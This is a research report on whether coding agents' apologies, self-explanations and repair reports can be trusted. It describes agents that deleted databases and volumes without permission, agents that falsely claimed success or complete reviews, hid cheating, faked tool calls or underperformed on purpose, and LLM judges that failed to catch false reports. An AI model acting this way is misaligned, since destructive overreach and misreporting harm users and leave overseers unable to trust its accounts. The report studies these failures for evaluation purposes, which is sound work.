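2. Each agent decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list, such as remorse or repairing trust.
3. Each agent saw what the other had decided and written.
4. Both chose again whether to cooperate or defect.

The table shows what happened after an agent apologised for a round in which it had defected.

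| Model | Cooperated after it alone had defected | Other agent cooperated in those rounds | Cooperated after both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that the agent would cooperate, but both apologised almost every time they had defected, which leaves few cases without an apology for comparison. Claude allows a better comparison. After defecting alone, it cooperated in 73% of the rounds in which it apologised and 41% of those in which it didn't. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49% of rounds) than when it didn't (94%). It also apologised in nearly every round in which it had been the victim, but then cooperated only about 20% of the time.

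The reasons that agents gave for apologising were no better a guide to what they did next. When they had been the only one to defect, Claude and Mistral often said that they were apologising to repair trust. Claude then cooperated in about 74% of these rounds, and Mistral in about 23%.

In a second experiment, an apologising agent could take on part of the other's penalty. When Claude did this after defecting alone, both agents then cooperated in only 3 of 14 rounds, compared with 9 of 16 when it only apologised. Mistral took on part of the penalty in all 30 such rounds, and both agents then cooperated in one of them. Among people, by contrast, an apology tends to seem more sincere when the person apologising gives something up.

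Some of the broken promises may have come from confusion. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both agents choose the cooperative option and then defected. In another, it described the option for defecting as cooperation. A user who sees only the message and the next move can't tell whether Claude was confused or acting strategically.

The models chose when to apologise, so these figures don't show that apologising affected whether they cooperated. The game also gives each player a reason to defect, whereas a coding agent gains nothing obvious by leaving a timeout at 30. Still, if an agent won't follow its apology with one easy choice, there is little reason to expect it to do better when the repair is difficult.

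### What apologies do to users

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. The number of apologies from ChatGPT was the strongest positive predictor of how much a student used it the following week. Its coefficient was 30.75, compared with 17.52 for the next strongest predictor, help with applying a theory. Signs of frustration from the student predicted less use.

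Ammari and colleagues attribute this to "repair gratification", the satisfaction of seeing a failed exchange put right. In one case, ChatGPT marked three statements as true and then gave the total as two. When the student pointed this out, ChatGPT apologised and corrected the number, and the student thanked it and moved on.

But the coefficient combines apologies that came with a correction, apologies that only admitted the error, and apologies that had become a reflex. In a 91-turn conversation about debugging, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns without producing a working fix, and the student gave up. Those 15 apologies count as much as 15 that came with successful repairs. For this reason, Ammari and colleagues warn designers against aiming for more apologies.

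There are other reasons for caution. The sample is small, and the models are old. Students who argue with ChatGPT will receive more apologies, and they may also be its most enthusiastic users. In a second analysis, apologies did not significantly predict how long students kept using ChatGPT.

The effect of repeated failure is clearer in research on robots. The review of earlier studies in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate. When a robot breaks a promise, trust falls more sharply than when it fails after a simpler attempt to make amends. In an experiment with repeated failures in *When Robots Say No* (2025), no strategy brought trust back to its original level, although the next failure may have come too soon for trust to recover.

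If people react to coding agents in the same way, "it won't happen again" is a poor thing for an agent to write. The promise may calm the user at first, but a second failure would then damage trust more than if the agent had just written "I edited the wrong file." The agent also has little basis for the promise, since it may not have access to the conversation in a later session.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking regained more of people's trust than robots that waited for approval or did nothing. It isn't safe to apply that finding to coding agents. The agent that emptied a user's profile folder in August had also set out, without asking, to correct what it took for its own mistake.

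Smith points out that victims can suffer further injury when they read more into an apology than it deserves. A developer, for example, might release code that is still broken because the agent's reply sounded as if it had understood the problem.

### Does the apology change what the agent does next?

There is a short argument that an apology can't affect the agent's behaviour at all:

1. An apology does not alter the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds to any given text.
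2. The model's next action depends on its weights and its context.
3. Therefore the apology changes nothing.

A language model's weights don't change during a session. A developer might later train a new model on the conversation, but that would be too late for this user, and the new model might not learn to avoid the error. So an agent that writes "I will remember this" is promising something that the apology alone can't deliver. Magnus and colleagues note that many chatbots retain nothing once the user closes the chat. Others can draw on earlier conversations, but users may not know whether that feature is on.

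The premise about the next action is also true, except that models usually generate words partly at random, so the weights and context determine the probabilities of different actions rather than a single certain action. The state of the project affects the next action only through the results that reach the context.

It doesn't follow that the apology changes nothing, because the apology becomes part of the context. Let *c* be the context before the apology, *m* the apology and *a* the next action. After the apology, the probability of the next action is P(a | c, m) instead of P(a | c). The apology would have no effect only if these were equal for every *m*, and neither premise implies that they are.

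The game experiments provide direct evidence that apologies in the context can affect a model's later behaviour. In one version, Ufeoshi and colleagues added an invented earlier round to the context and varied who had apologised in it. After both agents had defected, Claude apologised in about 98% of rounds if both agents had apologised in the invented history, but in 42% if only Claude had. Because the researchers chose the histories, Claude's own earlier choices can't explain the difference. Varying the history had no clear effect on Gemini. The effect on Claude was also on its readiness to apologise again, which is little help to a user who needs an error fixed.

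What matters for the repair is the content of the apology. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, a review of research on apologies by AI systems, list conveying information as one of an apology's functions, alongside comforting the victim and upholding standards of conduct. Compare two messages that the agent in the timeout example might write after the user reports that the value is still 30:

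- "I'm sorry, I should have been more careful."
- "I edited `settings.py`, but `settings_local.py` overrides it."

The expression of regret gives the model no information beyond what was in the user's complaint. It doesn't mention another file, so an edit to `settings.py` remains about as likely as before. The diagnosis names the file that controls the value, which should make an edit to that file much more likely at the next step and later in the session.

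A diagnosis written in an apology can also remain available to the agent after the reasoning behind it is deleted. An agent has little need to repeat the cause of an error in an apology while the reasoning that identified it is still in the context. But during the Claude Code bug in March, the harness deleted old reasoning and kept the rest of the conversation. A diagnosis in a message to the user would have survived, but an apology that said only "I should have been more careful" would have preserved nothing useful about the error.

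The diagnosis has to be right, however. An agent that wrongly blames an outdated cache has put a confident false statement into its own context and may act on it. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a repair. In the telecom tests by Dokme and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b often reported the error to the user but never corrected it, even when its prompt described the repair. A diagnosis sent without a tool request also can't influence anything until the user writes again.

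None of these studies compared a specific diagnosis with general regret in a coding session. A researcher could do so by inserting one of three messages just after the user's complaint: a correct diagnosis, an expression of regret of the same length, or a neutral sentence. The researcher would then measure how often the agent's next edit is to the right file. The researcher would have to write the messages, because an agent that finds the correct diagnosis by itself could probably have made the repair without stating the diagnosis.

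## Whether an agent's account of its own mistake can be believed

An agent's diagnosis of its own error helps only if it is right, and users often have only the agent's word for it. In its apology, the agent may describe what it did, what state the system is in, and why it acted as it did. Users can check its actions against the command log and inspect the system to check its state, but they usually have no direct way to confirm why the agent acted.

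### The Replit and PocketOS statements

Agents mix these statements. 80 Level quotes Replit's agent as writing that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". The agent added that the command had seemed safe because Drizzle, a database tool, had reported no changes.

| Statement about | Replit | PocketOS | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
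| What the agent did | It ran a database command without permission | It deleted a volume without reading the documentation | Read the log |
| The state of the system | A rollback would not work | None about recovery in the published confession | Read the documentation, then try the rollback |
| Why it acted | It panicked | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | No direct check |

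Parts of an agent's explanation can be checked. A full log would show whether the queries had come back empty and whether Drizzle had reported no changes, but it wouldn't show that either fact led the agent to run the command.

The false statement about the rollback was easy to check against Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the company's guide to restoring projects.

The PocketOS confession is more reliable about actions, since the deletion request that Crane printed confirms the main action. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive Git commands, and Crane found its quotations consistent with Cursor's published instructions and the project's own rules. But the agent had deleted a storage volume, not run a Git command, so it extended the rule by counting this as a violation. Its claim to have violated "every principle I was given" is almost certainly an exaggeration. The list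 of violations shows that the agent could find relevant rules when Crane asked. Crane reads it as showing that the agent had considered those rules before the deletion and disregarded them, but the list doesn't establish that.

The way users ask may also shape the answer. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke points out that Lemkin pressed Replit's agent hard and asked it to write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team. A model told to list its failings will probably produce a long list, whether or not each one contributed to the mistake.

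Without such pressure, agents often leave out or misstate what they did. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Gemma 4 26B's final reports falsely claimed compliance in 12 of the 20 runs in which it had broken a rule, while Qwen 3.8 27B's did so in none of its 10. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents at least partly disclosed their cheating in 259 of the 467 runs where it occurred (55%). Many of these disclosures were evasive, such as one that called a special case added to pass a test a "compatibility value".

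Newer models seem more forthcoming, but the evidence comes mainly from agents that had no cheating to disclose. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave agents tests that conflicted with their instructions. In a keyword count of reports from agents that didn't cheat, the share mentioning the conflict rose from 54.6% for models released before July 2026 to 87.2% for later ones. After correcting for disclosures that the keywords missed, the study estimated that about 83% of agents that didn't cheat mentioned the conflict, compared with 51% of those that cheated.

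### The sceptical argument

Statements about why an agent acted face a more basic objection:

1. The model writes the explanation after the act, from the text in its context.
2. That text need not contain the cause of the choice.
3. So the explanation may be only a plausible reading of the transcript.

Anyone who read the PocketOS log could infer that the agent had mistaken the volume for part of the staging environment. If a different model would write the same confession from the same log, the confession adds nothing about the agent beyond what the log shows, though it could still be a correct inference.

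People can also be wrong about why they acted as they did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

In the classic 2023 demonstration, Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models followed this pattern on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other reasons for their answers. Researchers later planted hints about the answer and found that reasoning models used them but mentioned them in only a minority of cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found rationalisations after ordinary prompts too, although less often in models that reason before they answer.

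It is hard to say how common the problem is now, and precise percentages from such studies deserve little weight because they can change with the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same reasoning in two ways and found 69.7% of it faithful by one method and 82.6% by the other. Reasoning counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint that had influenced the answer.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a way to test a model's explanation without trusting the model. They asked Gemma-3-27B about a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies, in the original case claiming 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the arguments `a` and `b` and left the arithmetic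 alone, it made the error in 1 of 30. The misleading names had caused most of the errors. A model could easily have blamed careless arithmetic instead, and the transcript would have contained no evidence against this.

### Recorded reasoning and internal states

A model that explains itself may have access to its recorded reasoning and internal activity, which an outside reader of its messages lacks. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) may therefore overstate the sceptical case when it asserts that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs.

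If the reasoning is still in the context, the agent can read what it wrote before it acted. In 34% of the cheating runs in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, for example, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. An investigator who has the reasoning should read it directly and not rely on the agent's later paraphrase. However, some companies release only a summary of the reasoning, and harnesses sometimes delete old reasoning, as Claude Code did in March because of a bug.

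Internal activity is harder to study. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first released in 2025. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as "dust", and added it to a model's activity while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to notice an injected thought.

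Another of these experiments comes closer to asking an agent about its mistake. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity at the point where it read the sentence. This made the model more likely to say it had meant the word, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced reply didn't have this effect.

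This result counts against the first step of the sceptical argument, because the model's answer changed with its earlier internal state even though the transcript was the same both times. But it supports the conclusion about reasons, because the model's explanation was wrong. Bread had "come to mind" only because Lindsey put it there.

Later work found the same gap between detecting an injected concept and naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections and correctly named at most 13.9%, depending on where in the network they injected the concept. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detecting and naming to largely separate mechanisms in Gemma3-27B.

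The same study found that models may detect more than they report. Weakening the model's trained tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), detection ranged from 0.3% to 39.9% when only the framing of the question and the background information changed. So a model's denial that anything unusual happened is weak evidence too.

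Researchers still dispute what these tests measure. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. They may have been reacting to anything unusual, whatever its source.

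In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, disturbed its internal activity on one of them, and asked it which one. A 32-billion-parameter model, fully pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant, answered correctly 89.6% of the time. But a simple classifier identified the sentence from the model's activity 99.1% of the time, and did better than chance even on an untrained network. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so a model may be able to locate it without being able to report why it chose a command.

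These results bear on the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked". Anthropic's study of emotion concepts, described earlier, found a pattern for "desperate" that made cheating more common, so a similar state could have influenced the agent. But a model doesn't necessarily report a state that influences it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that the model could learn to name without error. Yet when they asked about it in various ways, reports were more common than in matched controls only once, by 2.2 percentage points. The agent's use of "panicked" is therefore poor evidence that it was in any such state. The model learned from text by people, and a person who had wiped a database after seeing empty results might well use the same word.

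### Training models to confess

Developers can also train models to report on themselves. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model trained on fixed explanations came to describe its own behaviour more accurately than it described the behaviour those explanations were written for. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their answers, and the skill carried over to unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

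OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, on request, writes a separate report after its answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a reward model scored the report only for honesty, and admitting a violation never lowered the answer's score.

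In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, which fooled the weak model judging the answers. The model that wrote the letter admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. As training went on, the answers fooled the judge more often, but the confessions became more accurate.

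Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI defines it, this is the probability of both things happening, which is lower than the share of violations that go unconfessed:

P(no confession | violation) = P(violation and no confession) / P(violation).

If the model broke instructions in half of the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations, which is still low.

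OpenAI found that nearly all of the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise that it had made a mistake. A coding agent that wrongly believes `settings.py` controls the timeout doesn't know there is a mistake to report until evidence changes that belief. The method should work best for shortcuts that the model knows it took.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports follow-up tests that distinguish between admitting an action and admitting the reason for it. In one, the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a motive to fail on purpose. After confession training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. In another test, a monitor had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, and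 in many cases it did worse with the model's confession than with the model's recorded reasoning.

Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may confess more accurately than an outsider could because it has access to its earlier internal activity. They had not yet compared confessions about a model's own work with confessions about another model's, a test that would directly address the sceptical argument.

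### What an investigator can use

Investigators should check the log before relying on the agent's account, provided the agent could not alter the log. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites an investigation by Wijk and colleagues in which about 7% of transcripts contained faked tool calls. *TrajAudit* (2026) uses the task, trajectory, test code and test output to look for the decisive error in a coding run, without questioning the agent. Such logs are long and full of irrelevant output, so the agent's statement can still save time by suggesting where to look.

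An investigator can treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it as Karvonen and colleagues did. For Replit, that would mean restoring a copy of the project to the moment before the command, then running the agent perhaps 30 times with the empty query results and 30 times with normal ones. If it ran `db:push` far less often with normal results, the empty results probably contributed to the deletion. The test wouldn't show that the agent panicked. Because models choose partly at random, it would show what tends to trigger the command, not exactly what happened that day. Outsiders can't run the test because Lemkin didn't publish the full prompts.

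Reading a model's internal activity is not yet a good substitute for the model's own account. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI investigator three tools for doing this, and none helped the investigator predict which edits would change a model's behaviour.

A false statement doesn't prove that the agent lied. When Anthropic compiled examples of deception by models, a final review with complete information changed about 25% of the labels, largely because deception and confusion are hard to tell apart. Replit's agent may have been wrong about the rollback.

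If an agent says that data can't be recovered, an investigator should check that claim before considering motive. On Replit, the investigator should copy the agent's conversation before trying a rollback, because the conversation is part of the evidence and a rollback also reverts it, according to documentation quoted by The Stack.

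## Reported repair and actual repair

When an agent says it has fixed an error, anyone can test the claim by running the code. Most users don't do this every time, so they rely on the accuracy of such claims.

An agent needs four separate abilities to report a repair truthfully. In the timeout example, it would have had to notice that the value was still 30, find the line in `settings_local.py` that sets it, change that line, and describe accurately what it had done. It never found that line, so its edit did not fix the timeout and its report was false.

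An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured such abilities separately in older models. GPT-3.5 and an older Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the stronger DeepSeek, perhaps because a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to fix. *SAFE* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues in which finding the mistake was the main obstacle. But *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared revision by models and by people, and found that the weakest step varied with the task and the model.

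Cuadron and Gupta traced one run in which an agent, Claude Fable 5, identified an error that didn't exist. The agent was extending a small Python library through a series of requests, each in a new conversation.

1. An early request asked for a text format with no colon after an object's name. The agent's code did this correctly.
2. A later request asked only for a new function that handles lists. The agent wrote it and ran the project's own tests, two of which failed because they were out of date and still expected the colon.
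3. The agent remarked that this code lay outside its task, added the colon anyway, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

The report was true and the new function worked, but the agent had undone its own correct work from two earlier requests. Three requests later, the format was right again.

### Can a model correct itself?

In 2023 researchers disagreed about whether a model could improve an answer just by reconsidering it. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models a question, asked them to review their answer, and then asked the question again with the review included. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

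Earlier papers had reported gains from a similar procedure. Huang and colleagues found that some of those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The model therefore revised only its wrong answers, so revision could not lower its score. When Huang and colleagues used the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5's score on the everyday questions rose to 89.7%. In another earlier experiment, the request for a revision had contained fuller instructions than the original question. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the model scored 81.8% before correcting itself and 75.1% afterwards.

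They concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which *Cross-Context Review* summarises, found no earlier work in which prompted models successfully corrected themselves using their own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

Later work narrowed this conclusion. Developers began to train models to correct themselves instead of only asking them to. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two such methods, SCoRe and S²R, which reward successful corrections. Models that reason before answering also mostly lack the blind spot for their own errors that Tsui measured. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether self-correction helps may depend on the task, and that an improvement after outside feedback doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes.

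That last distinction is hard to draw for coding agents. An agent can run its code, so it seldom lacks feedback altogether. But if it has misread the request, its tests will probably contain the same misreading, and passing them is then little more informative than a second look at its own answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* suggests that a second look achieves so little because asking a model to reconsider gives it no information that conflicts with its first answer, so it tends to just write another one.

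### False success

False success is a report that a task is done when the system's state shows it is not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured it in two sets of published runs. In the first, agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, served simulated customers. One airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database. In the second, coding agents carried out tasks in personal apps, such as making payments or managing music.

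| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 393 | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom customer service | 442 | 3% |
| Coding agents in personal apps | 1,879 | 75.8% |

These are shares of failed runs. Across all 9,876 customer-service runs, successful ones included, about 6% were false successes.

In the telecom tasks the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent could. An agent may be less likely to falsely claim a repair to someone who can check. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only setting of this kind, had 15 false successes, and differed from the others in other ways. Telecom agents also admitted failure or handed the customer to a person in 79% of failed runs, which might reflect the kind of problem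 as much as the customer's ability to check.

The true share of false success in the customer-service runs could be higher than reported, because a program sorted failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" counted towards false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry" counted towards honest failure. The program labelled a message with both kinds of phrase "ambiguous", and 21% of failures received that label. An agent that wrote "I am sorry, your order has been updated" after changing nothing would therefore not count as a false success, although its behaviour fits this report's definition.

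The coding-agent figure is a poor guide to current agents. It comes from tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are all old now. It also covers only two of the four agent designs in the published data, because the other two never reported a failure, and it leaves out runs in which the agent stopped without reporting anything.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, but on reviewing rather than repairing. They asked 12 models to review a collection of files, such as a billing service's code, and to explain how they had scoped the review. They then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had read even one distinctive line of it.

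Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The proportions varied by model. Claude Opus 5 always said something about its coverage, but made a false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of 82 and didn't mention the gap in 54. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed the researchers' planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

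Falsely claiming to have read a file is less serious than reporting a refund that never happened, and reading selectively can be sensible. But each agent already had the evidence against its claim in its context, so it could have reported accurately without finding out anything new.

### Judges and word counts

A common way to catch false reports is to have a second language model, called a judge, read the trajectory and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the customer-service runs. The best score for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents had not seen, did not help.

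Confident closing messages seem to have misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them gave runs with phrases such as "has been processed" a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Such judges are most suspicious when the agent has already admitted failure, which is when a judge is least needed.

But the closing message can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose only from 0.58 to 0.64, and the other judges' scores stayed close to chance. The coding agents in the personal-app tasks wrote no closing message, and the judges failed there too, apparently because they took a long series of actions as a sign of success. Those judges saw only the agent's requests to the apps, without the replies, so they had little evidence to judge by.

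Advani also trained much simpler detectors, which learn from labelled runs which words and word pairs are typical of false successes. On tasks they had not been trained on, they scored about 0.83, and each check took about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for a judge. A person who reviewed the 10% of runs that one detector rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, but half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. Advani therefore recommends the detectors for choosing runs for human review, not as monitors that act alone.

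When flagging the same 10% of runs, the best judge reportedly found only 13% of the false successes. But the published rates imply that about half of the judge's test runs were false successes, compared with about 7% of the detector's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the judge's runs could have found only about a fifth of the false successes, so the comparison is less one-sided than it first appears. The discrimination scores, 0.83 and 0.64, are the fairer comparison because they don't depend on the proportion of false successes.

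A detector that looked only at the sequence of requests scored 0.95 on the coding agents. It picked up a pattern in which an agent reads data several times, changes nothing and reports success. But all 1,879 coding-agent runs had failed, so the detector was separating agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which their status reports already showed. The score doesn't measure how well the detector would distinguish false claims of success from true ones.

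The customer-service detectors also depended on subject-specific vocabulary. Their scores fell to 0.69 or lower when they moved between airline and retail tasks, though the simplest one recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 new examples of each kind. A company wanting to detect false repairs in its own code would probably have to label some examples first.

### The same wrong patch, five times

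A silent miss is work that the agent submits as complete but that fails tests the agent cannot see. This can happen without the agent writing anything false, because handing in the work presents it as finished.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 50 bugs from real Python projects, with five runs per model on each bug. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but only 44% of its patches passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its patches failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a patch in only 70% of its runs but fixed the bug in 50% of all its runs. Ranking the models by patches submitted would have put GPT-5 first and Gemini last.

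The five failed patches for a bug tended to resemble one another, and Mehta infers that the agent misread the bug in the same way each time. But they were compared with patches for unrelated bugs, which would differ anyway, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. For almost every bug, though, a model's five runs all passed or all failed, as one would expect from a consistent misreading. Users therefore can't treat agreement between repeated attempts as a sign that the answer is right.

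Asking for more care in advance didn't help much. When GPT-5 had to state its understanding of the bug before editing, its success rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0%. When it had to write a failing test first, the rate was 44.0%.

Mehta also gave the agents reports of bugs that were already fixed. The right response was to check and leave the code alone, but the agents edited it in 60% to 90% of runs. An edit made in response to a complaint is therefore weak evidence that the agent found anything wrong.

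### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta, both at Amazon, measured what happens when an agent builds on work that nobody has checked. From the histories of 140 open-source Python projects, they made 280 chains of 20 requests. Language models wrote the text of each request, mainly from the tests that the project's developers had added at that point, and the agents never saw those tests. Each step of a chain works as follows:

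1. The agent receives one request and the project as the previous request left it. The conversation is new, so the agent remembers nothing of the earlier requests.
2. It edits the code, runs any tests it likes, and submits when it considers the request done.
3. A separate program runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent doesn't learn the result.
4. The next request follows, whether or not the last one succeeded.

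Ten models attempted every chain eight times. A chain counts as completed if the project passes all the hidden tests after the twentieth request. The stricter measure also requires that the agent's work on every request succeeded when submitted and that no working feature broke along the way.

| Model | Chains completed | Chains completed under the strict measure | Requests completed inside chains |
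|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 75.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 66.2% |

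On average the agents completed 51% of chains, and 39% under the strict measure.

The same models do far better on single requests. Starting from code that had passed all its tests, they completed about 95% of requests if the developers had written the code and about 94% if the model had written it itself. Once verified, code by agents is therefore nearly as good a basis for further work as code by people. These figures may overstate the agents' performance a little, because they exclude, for each model, the 40 to 64 of the 140 projects on which it never produced verified code to start from.

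The lower figures in the table, 66% to 84%, use a stricter measure. Inside a chain, a request counts as incomplete if a test from an earlier request is still failing, even when the agent has done the new work perfectly. In the first attempts, 73.0% of requests left everything working, 8.6% caused a new failure, and 18.3% caused no new failure but left an old one in place. Most of the drop therefore comes from failures left by earlier requests.

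### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an agent fails 5% of requests, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through 20 requests without a failure is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. The measured strict rate of 39% is close to this and corresponds to a failure rate of about 4.6% per request. Cuadron and Gupta did the same calculation for each model with its own failure rate, and every prediction came within three points of the measured result. So the poor results on chains don't require the agents to get much worse as they go on. A small risk that recurs 20 times is enough.

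The calculation works only with the rate of first failures. Using the average share of requests completed inside chains, about 74%, would give 0.74²⁰, or 0.2%, which is too low because it counts one old failure again at every later request.

Failures aren't really independent, however. In the first attempts, 44 of the chains were completed by no model and 46 by all ten, whereas independent failures would produce fewer than one of each. When two models failed in the same chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time. The 5% is an average over many easy requests and a few that nearly every model fails.

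Some of those few may be unfair. When a model re-examined the doubtful cases by running the code, it attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to the hidden test, usually because the test contradicted the request or required more than it stated. If these were spread evenly, removing them would lower the failure rate to about 3.8% and raise the strict completion rate to about 46%. No person has yet reviewed the requests for completeness, but another model or attempt passed nearly all the requests that an agent had failed.

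The ordinary completion rate is 12 points above the strict one because agents sometimes repair earlier damage without being told about it. But only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, usually within the next two requests.

Unrepaired damage also makes later work harder. To separate this effect from the difficulty of the requests, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' own code and from a project with an unnoticed miss. Kimi K3 failed 5.6% of the requests on the developers' code and 25.0% on the damaged project. GPT-6 Astra failed 13.5% and 28.5%. Claude Fable 5 failed 13.1% and 21.8%, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

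### Why the agents did not notice

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. But submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions, which implies about 9% for the rest. So when an agent reports that its tests pass, a user learns almost nothing about whether it has fulfilled the request.

One reason is that the agents tested the new feature more carefully than the old ones. In 44% of first failures, the agent broke something that had worked, usually something it had built for an earlier request. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change three functions it had written one request earlier. It searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve, saw that the functions were new, and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. It then removed a use of them that the previous request had explicitly required.

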